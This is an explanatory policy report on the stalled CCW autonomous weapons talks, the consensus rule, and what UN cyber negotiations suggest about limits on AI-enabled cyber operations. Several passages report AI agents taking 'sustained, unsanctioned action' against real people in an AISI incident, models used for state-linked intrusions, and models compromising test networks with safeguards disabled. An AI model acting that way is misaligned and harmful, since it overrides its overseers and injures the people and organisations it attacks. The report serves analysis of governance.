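# Why the autonomous weapons talks stalled, and what that means for limits on AI-enabled cyber operations

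## The autonomous weapons talks and AI-enabled cyber operations

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013, governments have discussed whether to restrict such weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have agreed on guiding principles, elements of a possible agreement and a plan to keep working, but not on binding rules.

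In an AI-enabled cyber operation, an AI model does a substantial part of the work of breaking into or disrupting computer systems. No multilateral treaty deals specifically with these operations. If governments tried to negotiate one, many of the states in the autonomous weapons talks would take part, and they might face the obstacles that slowed those talks: a rule that lets one state block a decision, disagreements over definitions, major powers that don't want to be constrained, and commitments that are hard to verify. Whether each obstacle would also apply to cyber operations depends on how the Geneva talks work and what a cyber operation involves.

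### How the CCW works

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or that strike civilians indiscriminately. "Conventional" here means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which also requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

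The convention's main text contains hardly any rules about particular weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework that sets out how states join and how they may negotiate additions. The prohibitions are in five separate protocols. Protocol I covers fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, Protocol II mines and booby traps, Protocol III incendiary weapons, Protocol IV lasers designed to blind, and Protocol V the unexploded munitions that armies leave behind. A state joins the framework and then decides which protocols to accept. In July 2023, 119 of the 126 states then in the convention (there are now 128) had accepted Protocol I, and only 97 had accepted Protocol V.

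Any party may propose a protocol on a kind of conventional weapon that the existing ones leave out. One on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its advocates have an encouraging precedent in Protocol IV, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used blinding lasers in war. But blinding lasers were an easier case, because they are a single kind of device with a single, easily described effect, whereas designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

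All the parties meet once a year, and every fifth year the meeting is a larger Review Conference. The UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) quotes the first Review Conference's recommendation of this five-year interval. States outside the convention and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross may attend as observers.

These meetings matter chiefly because they issue mandates, which set what a negotiating body may produce, by when and with what legal status. UN guidance on the CCW lists deciding the expert group's mandate among the tasks of each yearly meeting and Review Conference. Delegates with a mandate only to discuss a subject cannot produce a treaty. New mandates tend to build on old ones. In the UN's *Final report* (2025) of a yearly meeting, the parties began by recalling the decisions of 2024 and 2023, which rested on a decision of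 2016. The parties take all these decisions by consensus, meaning without formal objection.

### The talks since 2013

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings of experts from 2014. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "weapons expert group"), which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and its delegates speak for their governments.

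In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify which weapons, if any, states should give up.

Serious drafting began under a mandate that the parties issued in 2023 for work from 2024 to 2026. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* records that the group was to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an "instrument", "without prejudging its nature". Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, from a treaty to a declaration, so a government that wanted a treaty and a government determined to prevent one could both accept the mandate, each expecting to win the argument later. The UN General Assembly, where states vote, leaned towards a treaty in late 2025 when it called on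 the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", but its resolutions do not bind the CCW.

The weapons expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the committee preparing the next Review Conference, according to a UN transcript. At that conference in November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

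### The stages of a cyber operation

A cyber operation usually has five stages, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The intruder first chooses a target organisation and learns what systems it runs and who works there. The second stage is to look for a flaw, which may be a software defect, a configuration mistake, or an employee whom a false message might deceive. The intruder then uses that flaw to enter the network. The first machine seldom holds anything of value, so the fourth stage is to move through the network and gain wider permissions. The intruder steals or disrupts something only in the final stage.

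In practice, an intruder who hits a dead end goes back to an earlier stage, looks for another flaw and tries again. Much of the cost of an operation is the skilled labor this takes, and this is the work that AI changes most. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes systems that can survey a target, identify vulnerabilities, write the code that exploits them and carry out the attack "in iterative cycles". It dates the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation to 2025, when groups linked to China used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure.

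Whether an operation counts as AI-enabled is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the work an AI model does. The model's role can range from polishing a deceptive email at a person's request to carrying out the rest of the operation once a person has named a target.

Espionage and disruption differ only at the last stage. A spy copies information and wants the victim's systems to keep running normally. Disruption means deleting or altering data, locking the owners out or shutting equipment down, and the victim notices because something stops working. In 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) highlighted cases including a ransomware attack (the attackers lock data and demand payment) on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which significantly affected the public. The NCSC also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a group that had compromised critical infrastructure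 in the United States. Cases like this are harder to classify, because an intruder sitting quietly in a power company's network may be gathering information or may be waiting for an order to switch something off.

This overlap makes a limit hard to draft. A ban on entering foreign networks would outlaw espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit in peacetime and which capable states practise routinely. Banning only disruption would still let an intruder complete four of the five stages.

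### What AI can do as of late 2026

The most informative public tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. In its earlier ranges, the attacker started inside a network with few defences. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of these in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two models from the US company OpenAI compromised this network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’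 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results show that a frontier model can find and follow its own route through a well-built network that nobody is guarding. They do not show how it would fare against alert defenders, or what a member of the public could do with the released version.

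The effect on real attacks is less clear. The NCSC judged in its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's report came more than two months before the Zero Energy results.

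These abilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can run and alter them outside the developer's control. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

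### Four kinds of limit

States can restrict a dangerous technology without banning it, and the CCW's protocols show several ways to do so. Four kinds of limit matter for cyber operations.

Limits on use govern how an actor may employ a tool. The 1996 version of Protocol II, for example, requires armies to keep mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. A cyber counterpart might require a person to approve any disruptive step before an AI model takes it. Such a rule would be weak because outsiders could see the damage but not whether a person had approved the step that caused it.

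Limits on targets put certain people or things out of bounds. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, though armies may keep the weapons. States could likewise declare hospitals or power grids off limits to cyber disruption. Such a rule need not mention AI, so its drafters would not have to define it. A hospital also usually knows when someone has disrupted its systems, even if it cannot tell who did it.

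Access limits decide who may have a tool. Protocol IV forbids the transfer of blinding lasers to any state or non-state entity. Access limits on AI models already exist, but companies and single governments have imposed them without any agreement between states. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount, gave it first to a consortium of firms that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before others found them. By early July the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. Such an order cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

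Limits on conduct concern what states do around an operation or after an accident, such as warning others, keeping records, answering questions and helping to repair damage. Protocol V has provisions on recording the explosive ordnance that armies use and cooperating to clear it. The obvious cyber equivalent is a duty to report incidents. On 28 July 2026 security staff at AISI detected unusual data transfers during a routine test, and the institute established that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It then published its findings in its *Incident Report*. A rule on conduct would oblige states to make such disclosures to one another, without requiring any of them to give up a capability.

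### Binding and non-binding agreements

Any of these limits could take the form of a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, so other parties can treat a breach as a legal wrong. A political commitment is a promise without that legal force. Examples include the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons and the norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that governments have endorsed at the UN. A state that breaks a political commitment may lose trust or face retaliation, but the breach is not in itself illegal.

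A binding rule can be less strict than a non-binding one. Protocol II of the CCW legally requires the parties to a conflict to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from mines, but commanders have considerable room to judge what is feasible. A non-binding pledge to report a serious cyber incident within a day would leave much less room for judgment. A treaty also does not bind states that stay out of it, and membership of the CCW's protocols is uneven.

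Political commitments appeal mainly because governments can conclude them quickly, often without a vote in parliament, and because reluctant states will sometimes accept in this form what they would refuse as law. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons see this ease as the problem, because a state can sign, claim progress and change nothing. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on these weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

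## How one objecting state can stop the Geneva talks

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one delegation can stop a decision that all the others support. Around 100 governments favour binding rules and only a handful oppose them, so the supporters would win easily in a body that votes. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Russia used the consensus rule against the agenda and then against the wording of the mandate.

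### Where the consensus rule comes from

Under Article 8 of the convention, if a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) agree to take up a proposed protocol, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. That conference "may agree" on a protocol, which it must adopt "in the same manner as this Convention". The word "consensus" does not appear in the convention, but governments adopted it by consensus in 1980, and the parties have worked that way ever since. By custom, therefore, a majority can call a conference but cannot make decisions there.

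Many international bodies that aim for consensus can fall back on a majority vote. The CCW has no such fallback, even for procedural disputes (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", and that any state willing to withhold agreement gains more leverage than its case merits.

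Changing the practice would itself take consensus, because each Review Conference has to confirm its rules of procedure again. According to a UN transcript, the committee preparing the conference had this confirmation on its agenda in September 2026, with a text from the 2016 Review Conference. The parties also wrote "by consensus" into the group's 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted, and into its 2026 mandate. The group would therefore have to work this way even if the parties began to vote at their own meetings.

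A state can object at three points. If it rejects the agenda, the meeting cannot formally start. If it rejects the mandate, later meetings have no authority to write a treaty. If it rejects the final text, the other states cannot adopt it there, even after years of drafting.

Governments have done all three. In 2006, after five years of work, the parties failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, which Austria's delegate noted with concern, according to the United Nations record of that year's Review Conference. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons and gave the expert group on those weapons ten more days of meetings. When the group next met, in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia held up the agenda and delegates spent much of the week in informal sessions.

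By late 2025, the parties were struggling to find a delegation willing to preside over the 2026 conference, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The group called this unsurprising, given that some states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers and insisted on informal meetings.

### The quarrel over observers

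The 2026 dispute began in two smaller meetings. On 12 and 13 November the parties to the protocols on unexploded munitions and on mines held their yearly conferences, and both ended without adopting an agenda. Russia would accept the agenda, the rules of procedure and the timetable only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken these terms, the whole slot would end.

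Russia was targeting the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The conditions would have covered every other observer too, including campaign groups. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany argued that they would undercut the conference president. The United States also objected, Løvold reports, so it and Russia, the two most powerful opponents of a treaty, were on opposite sides of a dispute that could have prevented any discussion of one.

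Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The advocacy organisation UNA-UK, cited in EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), says the Russian objections then pushed the talks into an informal format.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and they gave up on the opening part of their final declaration, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document. But they did adopt a mandate. An objection to the agenda can waste days and deprive a meeting of its formal standing, but it doesn't prevent the parties from making a decision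 at the end that they are all willing to accept.

A procedural objection is also the easiest kind to make, because a government can dispute speaking slots without saying anything about the weapons. The final document does not identify who objected or why.

### Three rival mandates

Meanwhile, the parties had three main proposals for the weapons expert group's next task. The group's mandate was about to expire, so without a decision it would have had no further work.

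Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the quickest route to a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, and argued that the group should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of discussing them again.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a second plan, released on 23 October by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee on the subject. The plan also aimed at a protocol but allowed another year.

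In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding text, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
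|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The five-year American plan offered twice as many meeting days in total as the seven states had asked for. The United States was willing to keep talking for a long time, provided the talks did not lead to a binding text. The adopted mandate combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of days and leaves open the question on which the two sides disagreed most.

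Some governments took a middle position. The European Union asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without insisting on a particular legal form, according to EconoTimes.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Delegates drafted the text behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. The account's outline matches news agency reports and the text the parties adopted.

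A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that somebody disputes. The bracketed text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The stated purpose had also narrowed, so that the new document would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

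On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few people knew what this meant, because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind.

During the night the pro-treaty side gave way a few words at a time. "Framework protocol" became "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then that presumption was dropped. At about 2:00 a.m. the draft on screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text read "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026),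 the negotiators came out with their compromise at 4:30 on Saturday 21 November.

The change of noun from "protocol" to "instrument" probably mattered more than the change of verb, which attracted the most attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. The Geneva text, by contrast, names only an "instrument", the same open-ended word as in the 2023 mandate. The majority lost "protocol", the only word that would have obliged the group to draft law.

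The mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The weapons expert group adopted its elements in September, after the United States and Russia had cut them down. The parties endorsed them and told the group to turn them into a complete text. The group must examine how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states to comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must also recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027, then from 30 August to 3 September, and will report to the parties' meeting in 2028.

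One state can still stop a protocol at any stage. The group needs consensus both to adopt the instrument and to decide what to recommend about its legal form, and the parties then have to accept the recommendation.

Officials and campaigners judged the text differently. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" and said the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, ABC News reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

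The Swiss assessment is fair if judged against the 2023 mandate, but generous compared with what most delegations had asked for on Tuesday.

### What the counts of support measure

Supporters of a treaty cite two large numbers, which measure different things. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine, including China, abstained. During the Review Conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument.

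Løvold reports that the October resolution urged the CCW to move on to negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. A government could vote for this while preferring voluntary guidelines, because the text does not specify a treaty. The resolution was also non-binding, so a yes vote committed a government to little. All UN members could vote, including those outside the CCW. North Korea, for instance, voted against the resolution but cannot block anything in the CCW because it has not joined the convention. The 163 votes show that very few governments oppose negotiations as such, but not how many want new law.

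The figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference. It is lower because support for a legally binding instrument is a more demanding test. But the campaign takes a side in the debate and did its own counting. Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than the title suggests.

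In a narrower count published in August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half the convention's membership. Løvold found that only about a dozen states supported the fastest timetable, a draft protocol within a year.

Support falls as the commitment becomes more specific, but a majority of the parties still supports negotiating, and a majority probably supports negotiating a treaty. Few governments oppose binding rules, but they include two of the largest military powers. The counts weigh every state equally, so they do not show how much a treaty would lose without these governments.

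### Did the rule cause the failure?

In the narrow sense, the consensus rule did stop the talks. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two-thirds of the states present and voting at a treaty conference can adopt a text by default. If all 98 states in the campaign's count were CCW parties and held the position the headline attributes to them, they would make up about three-quarters of the membership. Schialer's mandate would very likely have passed on a two-thirds vote, with the words "negotiate" and "protocol" intact.

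But the parties worked by the same consensus rule when they adopted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, a stricter protocol on mines in 1996 and the protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. The rule alone therefore cannot fully explain why they have adopted no protocol since. Issar's account, in which a habit of seeking agreement hardened into a veto, would explain the change. So would the change of subject, since armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas autonomy matters to nearly everything the large armed forces are building. Both explanations fit the record, and they are compatible, because a veto does the most damage when a powerful state has a reason to use it.

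Smaller states can also use the veto, including when they want stricter limits. In 2011 the United States and Russia both supported a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but some fifty states, most of them already committed to a stricter treaty, blocked it as too weak.

Before the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Any pro-treaty state could have done so at half past three on Saturday morning, but none did. A refusal would have left the weapons expert group without a mandate and autonomous weapons without specific rules. That result was acceptable to Russia and the United States but not to the treaty's supporters. The consensus rule gives each side the same veto, but a breakdown hurts only the side that wants something new, so that side made most of the concessions.

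Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the military powers in the talks, and that rules without them would achieve little. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed consensus and the participation of the states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 describes Tokyo's worry that Japan might accept limits that Russia, North Korea and China did not, leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

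There is some evidence that staying in the talks has changed states' positions. The United States entered the conference wanting a non-binding text and a five-year timetable, but accepted a two-year deadline and a mandate under which the group may still recommend a treaty. Russia, which had resisted negotiations of any kind, accepted the same terms. These are small changes for thirteen years of talks, and either government can still block a treaty recommendation.

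Critics reply that the powers' presence is worth little if keeping them there means accepting a text that constrains nobody. Reaching Critical Will complained in 2023 of "the persistent obstacles posed by consensus" and dismissed anything short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Belgium warned in October 2026 that a failure to adopt one would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with present-day threats. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would now have to pursue it elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had done.

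A majority vote would most likely have produced a mandate to negotiate, then perhaps a protocol in 2027 or 2028 with clearer prohibitions than anything Russia would sign. Under the convention, a protocol enters into force once twenty states have accepted it, so the supporters would have had more than enough states. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly not have joined. China, which abstained in October, is harder to predict. The protocol would have bound perhaps a hundred states, few of them leading developers of these weapons.

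Russia and the United States did not need a veto to avoid being bound, since each party chooses which protocols to join. The veto kept the protocol from existing, and so prevented a standard that allies, arms buyers and courts might have applied even to states outside it. A vote would have given the majority that standard, but not Russian or American compliance, which consensus has not produced either.

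The CCW covers conventional weapons, so governments would have to choose or create another forum for talks on AI-enabled cyber operations. The CCW's practice would not automatically apply there. Governments would have to settle the decision rule at the start, and Russia and the United States would again have a strong interest in consensus.

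## What UN cyber talks produced under consensus and under voting

UN members have negotiated about cyberspace under both consensus and voting rules. Since 2004, a series of bodies working by consensus has discussed how states should behave towards one another online. A separate committee wrote a treaty on cybercrime, and the General Assembly allowed it to decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. If the consensus rule were the main reason the Geneva talks stalled, the consensus bodies should have achieved little and the cybercrime committee a good deal, but the record only partly matches this.

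### The eleven norms of 2015

Between 2004 and 2021, six Groups of Governmental Experts (the "cyber expert groups") studied what the UN calls information and communications technologies, meaning computers, networks and the software on them. Each group had experts from a limited number of states, and its report could include only what all of them accepted. Four of the six groups produced reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The first three reports became the basis of discussion at the UN and elsewhere, according to *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

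The 2015 group, the most important one, had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel. They recommended eleven voluntary, non-binding norms in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or impairs its service to the public. But the norm covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so on a strict reading it rules out only what was already illegal. Because it concerns damage and impairment, an intruder who copies a power company's files, or waits in its network without touching anything, does not clearly breach it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had pushed for this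 norm.

Under another norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. This matters because attackers often work through computers in third countries, or live under governments that tolerate them. The norm covers only what a government knowingly allows, so a government can plead ignorance. But under a companion norm, states should also respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from their territory on another state's infrastructure, and a government that has received such a request can no longer claim it did not know.

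Under the norm on software flaws, states should encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them responsibly to the software's maker, rather than sell them or use them to break in, and should share information about remedies. The norm does not require governments to disclose flaws that their own intelligence services have found and are saving for later use.

The other norms include a commitment to "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques". Another is that states should not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, or use their own teams to mount attacks.

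The norms apply whatever tool an attacker uses, so they already cover AI-enabled operations. The group also said that norms do not prohibit anything international law permits, which probably helps explain why the most capable cyber powers could all accept the list. The General Assembly later called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the report.

### The 2017 breakdown

The next group, of 25 experts, ended without consensus because its members disagreed about the law that the 2015 norms had left vague. The United States wanted the report to state that cyber operations are subject to the right of self-defence, international humanitarian law, and the law of countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop a wrongful act). The 2015 group had avoided these terms, mentioning only a right to take measures consistent with international law and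 some principles of humanitarian law, such as distinction and proportionality.

The group ended in June 2017 without a report. According to *Back to Square One?*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, Russia, China and Cuba opposed the new language. The Cipher Brief reported that they feared naming self-defence would militarise cyberspace by treating cyberattacks as armed attacks, and would permit more capable states to respond with force. Michele Markoff of the US State Department concluded in *Explanation of Position* (2017) that the objectors believed their states could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

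The same statement shows that the United States was also willing to go without a report rather than accept a weaker text. Markoff thought a report without a clear position on the law would send a "potentially destabilizing signal".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* describes two explanations that circulated after the talks collapsed. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the text and Cuba blocked it at the last minute. In the other, the positions were irreconcilable and the collapse was inevitable. If Cuba alone was responsible, the consensus rule caused the failure, because a vote would have produced nearly the same report. The second explanation looks stronger, because Russia and China objected too and the disputed points were the ones the United States cared about most. A vote could have recorded a majority's reading of the law, but Russia and China,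 two of the states that most needed to accept it, would have rejected it.

Both sides lost little from the failure, since the 2015 norms remained in place. In Geneva in November 2026, by contrast, a breakdown would have left the weapons expert group without a mandate, so the treaty's supporters gave way.

### Agreement again, and a permanent forum

In 2018 the General Assembly continued the work by setting up a sixth expert group with 25 members and a working group open to every UN member state. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, the working group in March and the expert group in May.

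The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) reaffirmed the eleven norms and added guidance on applying them. Before blaming another government for an attack, for example, a state should weigh the technical evidence, the scale of the incident and its wider context, and should consult the other government. The group also noted that states might develop further binding obligations "if appropriate", cautiously acknowledging the possibility of a treaty of the kind Russia has long proposed.

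The group's mandate let governments submit their own views on how international law applies, which the UN would publish in a separate compendium. The experts did not have to agree on its contents, so the legal dispute that had ended the previous group was less likely to end this one.

A second working group held eleven sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, and finished in July 2025. Its final report, also adopted by consensus, kept the norms voluntary. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the group recognised that AI creates opportunities for development and that states need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. Securing AI systems is a separate matter from limiting what governments do with them.

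The working group also agreed on its own replacement, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technology security. This permanent body under the General Assembly meets in full once a year and has two smaller groups, one for security problems and one for helping countries build up their defences. It also works by consensus, and according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation*, many delegations stressed the importance of keeping it that way.

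The mechanism began with a quarrel over procedure, as the CCW conference would later in the year. At its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, Iran and Russia wanted the agenda changed to match the agreed mandate exactly. The session ended without an agenda or anyone chosen to lead the smaller groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, took the dispute into informal talks, and the first full session went ahead in New York from 20 to 24 July.

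AI has been discussed at the mechanism so far, but no commitment on it appears to have followed. On 22 July, Access Now, a digital rights organisation, asked governments to include the security risks of AI in the future work programme, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Russia argued for legally binding agreements at the session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. The European Union's summary, EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), opens with ransomware and attacks on hospitals.

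The mechanism could take up AI-enabled operations without a new mandate, because it already covers threats, norms and international law. That is an advantage over the CCW, where the parties must agree on a new mandate for the expert group each time the old one runs out. But any new commitment would need the agreement of every participating UN member, including all the major cyber powers.

AI may also weaken existing norms. Csernatoni and Pawlak point to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. They argue that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when machines act at scale for a few people. The territory norm is especially vulnerable because it depends on what a government knows about activity inside its borders.

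### Using the cyber norms for military AI

Some researchers see the cyber record as a model for military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR paper by Lopez Conte (2026), examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber norms. It highlights cooperation, accountability, confidence building and convergence between the two fields.

Confidence building is probably the easiest of these to transfer. The 2015 report recommended that governments name contacts for serious incidents, consult one another to avoid misreading events, and voluntarily share their national policies. None of these measures requires a state to reveal or give up a weapon, and they would work much the same way if an incident involved a military AI system. Accountability looks harder to transfer because the cyber norms depend heavily on international law to define what is wrongful, and governments in the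 CCW are still arguing about whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons.

The experts wrote the cyber norms after years of discussion in small groups, whereas the CCW talks have been open to all parties from the start. But the working groups of 2021 and 2025 reached consensus with every UN member invited, so consensus does not require a small membership.

### A treaty committee that could vote

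In December 2019 the General Assembly approved Russia's proposal for a new cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Many Western governments voted against it. A consensus rule would have stopped the project there, just as the CCW's consensus practice has kept a majority from opening negotiations on autonomous weapons.

Governments then disagreed about how the negotiating committee would make decisions. According to Walker, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, Russia wanted a simple majority while Western and Latin American states wanted consensus. Russia and many Western states play the opposite roles in the CCW. A government's preferred rule seems to depend on whether it expects to be in the majority. Some opponents of majority voting also argued that outvoted states would be unlikely to join the resulting treaty.

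In May 2021, Brazil proposed a compromise on how the UN cybercrime committee would make decisions, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions, over Russian and Chinese objections. The Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021) required the committee to seek consensus first. If the chair announced that every effort had failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting could decide a matter of substance.

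The committee used this fallback on 8 August 2024, near the end of its last negotiating session. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024), the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, proposed approving the draft by consensus. Iran objected to several provisions, and the chair declared that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted. Iran then asked for votes on deleting individual passages. The committee held seven votes and rejected every deletion.

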